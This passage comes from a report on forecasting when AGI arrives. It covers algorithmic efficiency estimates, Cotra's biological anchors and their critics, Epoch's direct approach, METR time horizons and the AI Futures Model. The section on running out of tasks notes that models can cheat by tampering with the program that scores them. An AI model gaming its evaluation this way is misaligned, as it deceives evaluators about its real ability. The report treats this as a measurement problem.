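Whitfill also compared the exponent β in Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' fit, about 0.04, with the value of about 0.37 from experiments that held methods fixed. A smaller exponent means that extra data helps less, so better methods must explain more of the improvement. As a first pass, this suggests that their exponential growth rate is about nine times too high. Taken literally, correcting it would reduce 3x a year to about 1.13x. Whitfill stresses that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. He would prefer experiments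 in which researchers set the compute or the methods themselves.

### Rebuilding the old methods

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) first ran ablations, experiments in which a researcher changes one part of a system and measures the effect. They used a small transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with 3.6 million parameters. For each change, they measured the compute needed to reach the same loss.

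Most individual improvements were small. A newer way of encoding word positions saved 1.44x, a newer activation function 1.17x, and a better optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters) 1.67x. Moving a normalisation step earlier in each layer saved 1.87x. Different schedules for training step size made less than 5% difference.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates, including one for replacing the older LSTM design (which processes text one piece after another), gave a predicted total gain of 21.7x. When Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer directly with an LSTM at the same loss, the gain was only 7.9x. They suggest, by analogy, that a Model T engine would perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T, so swapping one part at a time makes each part look more important than it was.

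They then added generous estimates from other research for three improvements they had not tested: 2x for designs that use only some of their parameters at a time, 3x for better data, and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into units. This brought the total to about 76x. The historical trend gives 22,000x, which is about 290 times as large.

To look for the missing gains, they trained LSTMs and transformers with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The loss, minus a floor that no model can get below, fell as a power of compute. The exponent was 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.089 for one without four of the improvements made since 2017, so those improvements helped about equally at every scale tested. The LSTM's exponent was only 0.067, so the transformer's advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the compute given to the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much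 compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

Another gain that depended on scale came from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data. Under a 2020 rule named after Jared Kaplan, developers put most of any extra compute into larger models. Under the later Chinchilla rule, they increase both model size and data about equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from published formulas instead of measuring it, assuming that developers followed each rule in turn. The table gives their totals at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical compute budget in 2023. The shares are on a logarithmic scale.

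| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7x | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6x | 12% |

Together, these gains come to about 3,360x between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1x a year. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20x, less than the 32x that hardware would gain over ten years if its efficiency doubled every two years.

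The main weakness is that the 2023 figures extrapolate about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest models in these experiments, which used roughly 10^17 FLOP. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured result at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. The two large changes accounted for most of the gain across that range. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have tuned transformers far more thoroughly than LSTMs, and that an LSTM with better settings might scale better than theirs did.

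### Many small steps or a few large ones

Many researchers had pictured algorithmic progress as a steady accumulation of small improvements. Genewein and colleagues still say that the gains come largely from these. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues provide some supporting evidence. They estimated that the transformer contributed a gain of about 7x (95% interval 3.3x to 46x), or roughly a fifth of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, and found no clear slowdown after it appeared. Hernandez and Brown quote an earlier review of fields such as chess programs and physics simulation, which found that improvements tended to be incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve over the years.

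A smooth curve can also come from a single large advance. If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, and developers use more compute every year, the measured gain rises steadily even in years when nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same methods. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a constant 2x when measured against a standard modern transformer.

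But the experiments probably undercount small improvements. Some save little compute but make training more stable, and others speed it up without changing the number of operations. Developers might not have been able to train very large transformers without these changes. The work also stops at 2023 and includes no experiments on data, which may be the main source of recent gains.

One very large change and one moderate one most likely produced most of the pre-training gains up to 2023, while many small changes made those gains usable. Cunningham and colleagues treat it as conclusively shown that algorithmic progress has favoured large scale, but that is too strong for results that depend on such a long extrapolation. Ho, Denain and colleagues thought progress might depend on scale but did not have enough data to test this.

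### Trusting the trend for three more years

For frontier training, an estimate of 2x to 10x algorithmic progress a year seems reasonable, with 3x to 6x most likely. Over three years, the full range compounds to between 8x and 1,000x, and the most likely range to between 27x and 216x.

Forecasters should not put a catch-up rate into the formula for effective compute. If physical compute grows 5x a year and efficiency improves 3x a year, effective compute grows about 3,400x in three years. If efficiency improved 60x a year instead, effective compute would grow 27 million times over the same period. Rates that include the switch from LSTMs to transformers carry a smaller risk of double counting. A forecaster who extrapolates how today's transformers improve with compute has already counted their growing advantage over older designs, and so should add only improvements on today's methods.

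The trend may also depend on continued growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of a 63% yearly gain over LSTMs assumes that compute grew 4.1x a year. If it had grown only 1.49x a year, the rate from chip improvement alone, the gain would have been about 15%. Slower growth in compute could also delay the discovery of new methods, since a method that helps only at large scale may show little benefit in a small test. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also list limits on compute and data among the things that could slow software progress, though they say it is unclear whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs.

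The efficiency trend is therefore most reliable through about 2028, while developers are still opening large new data centres. For 2029, a forecaster who expects compute growth to slow should also expect a smaller efficiency gain, unless there is evidence that AI systems doing research have begun to raise it. Treating the two growth rates as independent would make the forecast too confident, because a slowdown in compute growth could also slow efficiency gains.

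## From a compute requirement to an arrival date

To turn growth rates into an arrival date, a forecaster also needs to know how much effective compute AGI requires. Nobody has built AGI, so there is no training run to measure. Most forecasters who tried to estimate the requirement started from the human brain, the one known example of general intelligence.

### Matching the speed of the brain

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, based their forecasts on how many operations a second the brain performs. Forecasters in this tradition projected the falling price of computing forward to the date when a machine as fast as the brain would be cheap, which might mean $1,000 or $10,000. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg each predicted AGI in the late 2020s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

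In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, told Filan (2021) that such forecasts gave dates that were too early. A computer fast enough to run the brain's "program" is of little use until developers find that program through training, which takes far more computation than running the finished model.

The AI Futures Project thinks these early forecasts have held up surprisingly well compared with what others were probably predicting at the time. Moravec's first date, 2010, was wrong, and the late 2020s, which Kurzweil and Legg predicted, are not over. If Kurzweil and Legg turn out to be right, it will be partly because the method made two offsetting errors, leaving out the cost of training and assuming a very small budget.

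### Cotra's six anchors

In a 2020 draft report, Cotra tried to estimate the missing training cost. She wanted to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, which she defined as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. As a proxy for that date, she estimated when a developer could afford to train a single model that would have this effect once many copies were in use.

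She estimated that the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, because it has about 10^15 synapses, each firing about once a second and doing roughly one FLOP of work per firing. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith, who had studied the question in detail, gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Neurons may also do complicated processing internally. But synapses outnumber neurons by about a thousand to one, so this processing would make up most of the total only if each neuron did more than a thousand times as much work as a synapse.

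Cotra then assumed that a transformative model would need ten times the brain's speed, or 10^16 FLOP per second. She thought the model could be somewhat less capable than a person, which might reduce the requirement by a factor of ten. But human designs tend to be worse than evolved ones. Cameras, for example, are bulkier than eyes and capture less detail. To account for this, she raised the requirement by a factor of about a hundred.

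She then estimated the compute needed to train the model from the compute needed to run it, using trends in how much data larger networks need. Training a network of this size would take about *H* × 10^30 FLOP, where *H* is the effective horizon length, or roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. For a person, that feedback takes a second when playing a slot machine but may take ten years when founding a company.

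The right horizon depends on whether developers can break long tasks into short ones. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky's summary of Cotra's report, gives the example of writing an essay. If a model learns to write a good next sentence, it could write the whole essay by repeating that step, without needing a million attempts at complete essays.

Cotra considered three ranges for *H*: 1 to 1,000 seconds, 1,000 to 1 million seconds (about 12 days), and 1 million to 1 billion seconds (about 32 years). Their logarithmic midpoints are about 32, 32,000 and 32 million seconds, which give requirements of about 3 × 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 3 × 10^37 FLOP. The table shows the slightly different medians in Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, along with three anchors that Cotra derived in other ways.

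| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | Computation in a brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 1,000 seconds | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
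| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | All the anchors are far too low | n/a | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from 10^15 FLOP per second for about 10^9 seconds, or 10^24 FLOP. That was within a factor of ten of what OpenAI had used to train its 2020 language model GPT-3, which was not transformative. Cotra adjusted the figure upward, partly for that reason. For the evolution anchor, she multiplied about 10^16 seconds by 10^20 animals alive at any one time and by 10^5 FLOP per second per animal, treating every animal as a nematode worm.

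Adding the weights from the smallest anchor to the largest gives 30% before the medium-horizon anchor and 60% once it is included, so the median of Cotra's distribution lies within that anchor. Astral Codex Ten swaps the short-horizon and long-horizon weights, but the median stays in the same anchor.

The economist David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, and his main criticism concerned this weighted mixture of the anchors (*Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*). A mixture makes sense if one anchor is right and nobody knows which. If each anchor is instead a noisy measurement of the same quantity, a forecaster should combine them into a narrower estimate. Mixing two equally reliable estimates of 10^32 and 10^36, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, gives a standard deviation of 2.8 orders of magnitude, while combining them as independent measurements gives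 1.4. Cotra's mixture seems more appropriate because her anchors reflect incompatible theories of what training has to accomplish.

### What a developer could afford

Cotra next projected how much compute a developer could buy each year and how far better methods would stretch it.

- In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP. She assumed that the price would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling by six orders of magnitude.
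- She expected spending on the largest run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest country's GDP.
- She assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, up to a limit that varied by anchor.

In a rough calculation for 2050, twelve halvings of the price of compute would let a dollar buy about 4 × 10^20 FLOP. If US output grew 3% a year from $21 trillion in 2020, 1% of it would be about $500 billion, enough for 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Cotra capped the efficiency gain for the medium-horizon anchor at about 1,000x, which brings the total to 2 × 10^35 effective FLOP. That is more than the medium-horizon anchor requires, but far less than the long-horizon one does.

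Her full model allowed for about 22 orders of magnitude of uncertainty in the compute requirement. It gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision. She thought the probabilities were too high for early dates, because the model left out bottlenecks such as regulation, and too low for late dates, because researchers would probably find other routes by then. When she released the draft in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that many of the inputs were uncertain.

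Astral Codex Ten pointed out that four of the six anchors led to dates within twenty years of 2050, even though their compute requirements differed enormously. This agreement is weak evidence for 2050, because the anchors all relied on much the same projections of prices, spending and algorithms. If those projections were too slow, every anchor's date would be too late.

### The direct approach

Epoch later proposed a "direct approach" that estimates the requirement from language models and makes no use of the brain. It relies on scaling laws, which are fitted curves that relate a model's loss to its training compute. Loss has a floor, because nobody can predict human text perfectly. The gap between a model's loss and that floor measures how much the model's text differs statistically from human text. As the gap shrinks, a judge needs to read more text to tell the two apart. For a perfect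 judge:

length of text needed ≈ ln(odds the judge wants) / gap per token

If a model could write paper-length text that a judge could not distinguish from a scientist's, it could presumably do the intellectual work that goes into scientific papers. The compute needed to train that model would be an upper bound on the compute needed to automate this work, because developers might find a way to build an AI that does the same work with less compute.

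Suppose, for illustration, that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP has a gap of 0.1, and that the gap is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power of 0.15. A perfect judge would need 46 tokens to reach odds of 100 to 1. Fooling that judge for 4,600 tokens, about the length of a short paper, would require a gap one hundredth as large and about 2 × 10^38 FLOP. Human judges are less perceptive. If they need ten times as much text as a perfect judge, fooling them for 4,600 tokens would require a gap only one tenth as large and about 5 × 10^31 FLOP.

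One uncertain assumption about human judges therefore changes the answer by almost seven orders of magnitude. The approach also assumes that scaling laws hold far beyond the largest models trained so far, that developers can find enough suitable text, and that predicting ordinary text well eventually requires the skills of a scientist. If a model could imitate papers without being able to do the research behind them, the result would not be an upper bound on the compute needed for AGI.

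### From the requirement to a date

Once a forecaster has chosen a requirement, the conversion is simple if effective compute grows at a steady rate:

years until arrival = log10(requirement / compute today) / log10(yearly growth factor)

This illustration starts from 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, about the size of the Grok 4 training run, and uses three possible requirements, each stated as the FLOP needed with 2025 algorithms. Growth of 15x a year combines 5x from physical compute and 3x from algorithms. The last column assumes 15x a year for three years and then 4.5x a year, the rate if spending on the largest run stops growing while chips and algorithms keep improving.

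| Requirement | 15x a year | 6x a year | 15x for three years, then 4.5x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^30 FLOP | 2.8 years | 4.2 years | 2.8 years |
| 10^33 FLOP | 5.4 years | 8.1 years | 7.2 years |
| 10^36 FLOP | 7.9 years | 12 years | 11.8 years |

Raising the requirement a thousandfold delays the arrival date by 2.6 years if effective compute grows 15x a year, and by 3.9 years if it grows 6x a year. Slower growth therefore widens the gap between the dates of forecasters who disagree about the requirement. Two forecasters who favour the lowest and highest requirements would be about five years apart at 15x, almost eight at 6x, and nine if growth slows after three years. The slowdown would not affect the date for the lowest requirement, 10^30 FLOP, because effective compute would reach it before growth slowed.

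A forecaster who is unsure of the compute requirement can assign a probability to each possible value. The chance of arrival by a given year is then the chance that the requirement is no higher than the effective compute available by that year. If the three requirements in the table were equally likely, the chance of arrival within six years would be two in three if effective compute grew 15x a year, and one in three if it grew 6x a year.

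### Whether the brain is a useful guide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, rejected Cotra's whole method. He argued that the compute an AI needs depends on its design and can't be determined from facts about the brain. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the objection with a Victorian scientist who wonders when people will build spaceships. The moon travels through space, so the scientist predicts that space travel will begin in the year ships become as big as the moon.

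Yudkowsky also doubted that better methods act like a multiplier on compute. If algorithmic efficiency doubles about every three years, it improves by roughly 8x to 16x in a decade. Someone in 2006 should then have been able to match AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion Go program of 2016, with 8 to 16 times the compute it used. But in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with more than a few layers, so that much extra compute would probably not have been enough.

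Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that most of this criticism is aimed at assumptions Cotra did not make. She estimated how much compute it would take to build transformative AI by training one enormous model with 2020 methods, but did not claim that developers would build it that way. Epoch AI describes the resulting date as a "soft upper bound", since people may find a method that needs less compute. Karnofsky makes the same defence in the title of a later post, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

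This answers part of the objection, because the brain hardly fixes the requirement if the distribution covers 22 orders of magnitude. But the defence works only if the high anchors are upper bounds, and even the evolution anchor may not be. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's report* points out that evolution also needed an environment for animals to live in, and simulating one could take more compute than simulating their brains. Karnofsky still considers the anchor very conservative, because machine learning can improve a model much faster than natural selection can improve animals.

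The defence also does not support a median. An upper bound can show that transformative AI is likely this century, but to get a median of 2050, Cotra had to choose weights, and she relied heavily on judgement.

Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did. He argued that if current methods would succeed only in the 2050s, researchers would probably invent better ones before then. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander judged that no such paradigm shift had occurred and that progress had been smooth and measurable, as Cotra assumed. But he thought Yudkowsky had been basically right to expect a date before 2050, since either current methods or new ones were likely to work by then.

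### Inputs other than compute

Another objection is that a developer could have enough compute and still be unable to build the AI. Karnofsky points out that training also takes researchers, experiments and, perhaps most importantly, a way to give the model a huge number of attempts at the tasks that matter. Letting a model run a laboratory a million times and scoring the results is much harder than letting it predict the next word a trillion times. Cotra acknowledged that a lack of data and training environments could make her dates too early.

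Karnofsky replied that needing some breakthroughs does not by itself make the forecast too early, because researchers have decades to make them. He added that if one weakness holds back an otherwise lucrative technology, money and talent will flow toward fixing it. These replies are stronger for a forecast of 2050 than for one of 2030, because a forecaster who gets an early date from fast growth in compute leaves only a few years to solve every other problem.

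Daniel Kokotajlo, who now works at the AI Futures Project, defended the method differently in a comment on Cotra's post. He wrote that someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can still use the model by raising the compute requirement and then lowering it over time at the rate data collection improves. The model can accommodate this, but the requirement then stands for everything developers lack, and comparisons with the brain are little help in estimating its size.

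Recent experience gives the objection some support. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* argues that training on problems with automatically checkable answers has produced much more uneven and less general abilities than people expected. If so, extra compute helps most on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and a single compute threshold for all cognitive work is misleading.

Relying on a single threshold could also make the forecast too late. Cotra noted that several specialised models might together transform the economy before anyone could train one general model to do it. Karnofsky added that AI well short of the threshold could earn enough to pay for larger training runs, or help researchers make compute cheaper.

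### Cotra's assumptions and what happened

Cotra's assumptions about growth in spending and the price of compute implied that the largest training run in 2025 would use about 4 × 10^26 FLOP ($1 billion at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar). Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26, which is very close for a five-year forecast of a quantity that was growing several-fold a year.

Cotra was much further off on algorithms. Alexander compares the forecasts with Epoch's data, using John Crox's 2025 report card on Tom Davidson's model, which extended Cotra's to include AI that does research. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, including about 1.3x from better algorithms. Epoch's figures gave 10.7x a year, with physical compute growing 3.6x and algorithms contributing 3x. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the error. The share would be closer to 60% if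 physical compute grew 5x a year, as Epoch now estimates for the largest language models.

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because she expected slower progress on a broad goal than on a narrow test that researchers could optimise for directly. According to Alexander, AlexNet's performance was an easy target with little room left for improvement, while methods at the frontier were improving faster.

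A rough calculation shows how much each error moved the date. The table gives the year when effective compute reaches the medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10^34 FLOP. Cotra's path for physical compute starts at 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and grows 1.87x a year, the rate implied by her assumptions about spending and price. The updated path starts at 5 × 10^26, grows 5x a year until 2028 and then grows at Cotra's rate. The calculation leaves out her limits on spending and algorithmic progress.

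| Physical compute | Algorithms improve 1.3x a year from 2020 | Algorithms improve 3x a year from 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra's path | 2044 | 2032 |
| Updated path | 2040 | 2030 |

Correcting the algorithmic rate brings the date forward by 10 to 12 years, and correcting physical compute by 2 to 4 years. This fits Crox's finding that putting Epoch's figures into Davidson's model moved the predicted date for AGI to 2030.

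The early dates also depend on dropping Cotra's limit on total algorithmic progress. At 3x a year, efficiency passes her 1,000x limit for the medium-horizon anchor in 2026, and the 2030 date requires a gain of about 100,000x. With the limit in place, the faster rate would move the date on Cotra's compute path only from 2044 to 2043. A forecaster who updates Cotra's model to get 2030 is therefore assuming that algorithms can still improve a great deal, which can't be confirmed from progress up to 2026.

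The spending limit may help explain why an early test made the model look more robust than it was. In 2022 Alexander changed the weights, cut the spending limit to 0.1% of GDP, slowed economic growth and the fall in chip prices, and shortened the halving time for algorithms to 1.5 years. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. But he changed several inputs at once, and the faster algorithmic progress worked against the slower economic growth and the slower fall in chip prices.

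Others got very different dates from Cotra's model. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, changed the inputs and got a median for AGI of 2030 or earlier. He thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for key growth rates instead of distributions. The blogger Nostalgebraist had warned that a seemingly complicated model could depend on one or two weakly supported numbers, including the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecasts that were common by early 2026. She would have given those dates more probability if she had used a wide range for the algorithmic rate.

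Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent teams test the core assumptions of influential compute-based models and compare the models' predictions with what happens. The record since 2020 shows the value of doing this, but so far it mostly tests the growth rates, because the compute requirement is harder to check. If algorithms have improved 3x a year since 2020, the Grok 4 training run was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, more than ten times the median for the lifetime anchor. Transformative AI did not follow, so that anchor was probably too low. The record does not show which of the higher anchors, if any, is right.

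Davidson's model and GATE, a later model from Epoch, took their compute requirement from Cotra's method, so they share this uncertainty. The AI Futures Project no longer uses the brain to set the requirement. It now estimates how much effective compute AGI needs by extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, which it considers better evidence than any comparison with biology.

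## Extrapolating what AI systems can already do

Forecasters can also measure what AI systems do now, estimate how fast they are improving, and extend the trend to the ability they care about. This requires a scale that gives meaningful scores to both a weak model from 2019 and a strong one from 2026. Most tests don't cover that range, because within a few years models answer nearly every question correctly and researchers have to switch to a harder test. METR avoided this problem by rating tasks according to how long they take people.

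### How METR builds a time horizon

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), combined three sets of software and research tasks. The easiest take a developer a few seconds, and the hardest are research problems that occupy an expert for a working day. METR timed people with relevant expertise on these tasks. It then ran each AI model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the results:

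chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the length of task on which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*, a formula that METR (2026) also uses:

horizon at success rate *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's original time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would complete about 89% of ten-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. Its 99% horizon would be only about half a minute, though METR's data provide little evidence about such high success rates. A user who can check the output and try again may care most about the 50% horizon, while someone who leaves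 the AI unsupervised needs a much higher success rate.

### The series and its doubling time

The GPT-2 figure below comes from METR's original task set, as reported in Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. The next four come from a revised set, Time Horizon 1.1, which METR (2026) introduced in January. The last two come from METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

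| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | evaluated March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

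The exact values are uncertain. Revising the task set alone raised METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon by more than half. In March 2026, METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake, lowering its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, so the January values are somewhat too high.

The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series, 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. As the table shows, the horizon doubled about every seven months from GPT-2 to GPT-4, about every six from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about every three from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6. The period matters so much because a line through only the last two years reflects the fastest of these rates rather than the average over the whole series.

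Choosing a period therefore means judging whether the recent pace will last. A short period includes few models, so a temporary burst could look like a trend, but a long one includes years when developers used very different methods. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* adds that the faster trend may partly reflect METR's choice of tasks, because developers have concentrated on coding. The next table projects each rate forward from Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours.

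| Doubling time | One month of work (167 hours) | One year of work (2,000 hours) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 7 months | April 2028 | May 2030 |

A doubling time of around four months seems the best single choice. It is based mostly on recent models but doesn't require the fastest estimate, which predates METR's correction, to hold.

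### Running out of tasks

METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable when measured with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The January revision included 31 long tasks, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. When a model completes nearly everything in the set, a few results on the longest tasks determine its horizon.

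Errors in measuring how long tasks take people affect the time horizons more than the trend. METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in those times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them up or down by a factor of 2.3. At a four-month doubling time, a factor of 2.3 shifts the forecast date by about five months. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had more skilled people attempt the harder tasks, which could also bias the doubling time.

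Models can also cheat, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them. Suppose a model honestly completes 8 of 20 long tasks and cheats on 6 others. Its success rate is 70% if the evaluators count cheating as success, 40% if they count it as failure, and 57% if they drop those six tasks. The rule they choose therefore determines whether the model's 50% horizon is longer or shorter than the 20 tasks.

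In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tried to extend the measurements. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

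These results matter for forecasts of automated research, which requires good judgement about what to study as well as coding skill. It may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, so developers can't reward good choices in training as easily as correct programs. Judgement could therefore improve more slowly than coding.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale of ability, so it doesn't depend on one set of tasks. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The best score rose 16.5 points in the first 21 months and almost 25 in the next 21. Epoch estimates that the pace changed around April 2024 and that the best score has since risen about 90% faster than before, at roughly 15 points a year.

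In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique from November 2026, Ramez Naam notes that about five ECI points have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, in line with METR's recent trend. This is only partial confirmation, because the two measures cover many of the same models and both consist largely of problems with checkable answers, where the new training methods work best.

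A forecaster using the index also has to decide which score would be enough to automate a job, because an ECI of 190, for example, doesn't correspond to any particular work an AI could do.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model projects how effective compute will grow, including the gains from AI that does research, and when it will reach the level an automated coder requires. The AI Futures Project first estimated that level from time horizons alone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two alternatives, coding uplift and company revenue.

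To use time horizons, a forecaster chooses the horizon that an automated coder would need and estimates how quickly the horizon grows with effective compute. Lifland and colleagues say it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also say people disagree strongly about whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

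They now give the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. With no help from AI the factor is 1, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. A simplified version of their method is:

months until automated coder = doubling time × log2((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2x uplift today, 20x for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift above 1x. Going from 2x to 20x therefore takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. That date depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. A METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x but probably underestimated it, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an Anthropic staff survey, the average answer was 4x. With Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged,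 1.2x would give May 2029 and 4x would give September 2027.

The doubling time is uncertain too. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which implies that uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues corrected this to about 3.5 months because one unusually strong model had come out ahead of trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to researchers who think growth is slower. Employees may well exaggerate how much AI helps them, but a constant exaggeration would affect the estimated growth rate less than the estimated level of uplift.

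For the revenue method, the group fits an exponential curve to the leading developer's annualised revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The forecaster then guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power the company uses to serve customers.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he took as some reason for more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the finishing point for each method and all three rely on the same projection of effective compute. Lifland and colleagues say they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing their estimates, but acknowledge that they may still have favoured their existing views.

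### When each doubling gets easier

The horizon grows exponentially if every doubling takes the same time, and superexponentially if each doubling takes less time than the one before. One argument for superexponential growth is that a person who can manage a one-year project usually needs few new skills to manage a two-year project, whereas going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may require more.

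The effect on dates is large. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at about four hours. The table starts from that horizon in April 2026 and assumes the first doubling takes four months. It then covers three cases, in which each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same time, or 10% more.

| 80% horizon needed | 10% less | Same | 10% more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
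| 1 year of work | April 2028 | March 2029 | October 2030 |
| 3 years of work | June 2028 | October 2029 | January 2032 |
| 10 years of work | September 2028 | May 2030 | September 2033 |

In the first column, the requirement hardly affects the date, because the doublings become so short that the horizon would reach infinity 40 months after the start. In the last column, a tenfold higher requirement delays the date by almost three years. It is hard to tell from the measured trend which column is right, because the horizons are so uncertain that a 10% change in the length of each doubling is hard to detect.

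The effect can be larger in the full model, where doublings depend on effective compute rather than on time. If compute grows more slowly, the horizon does too, unless doublings get easier fast enough to compensate. One reader of the December 2025 version found that removing the assumption that doublings get easier moved the forecast for the automated coder to 2042.

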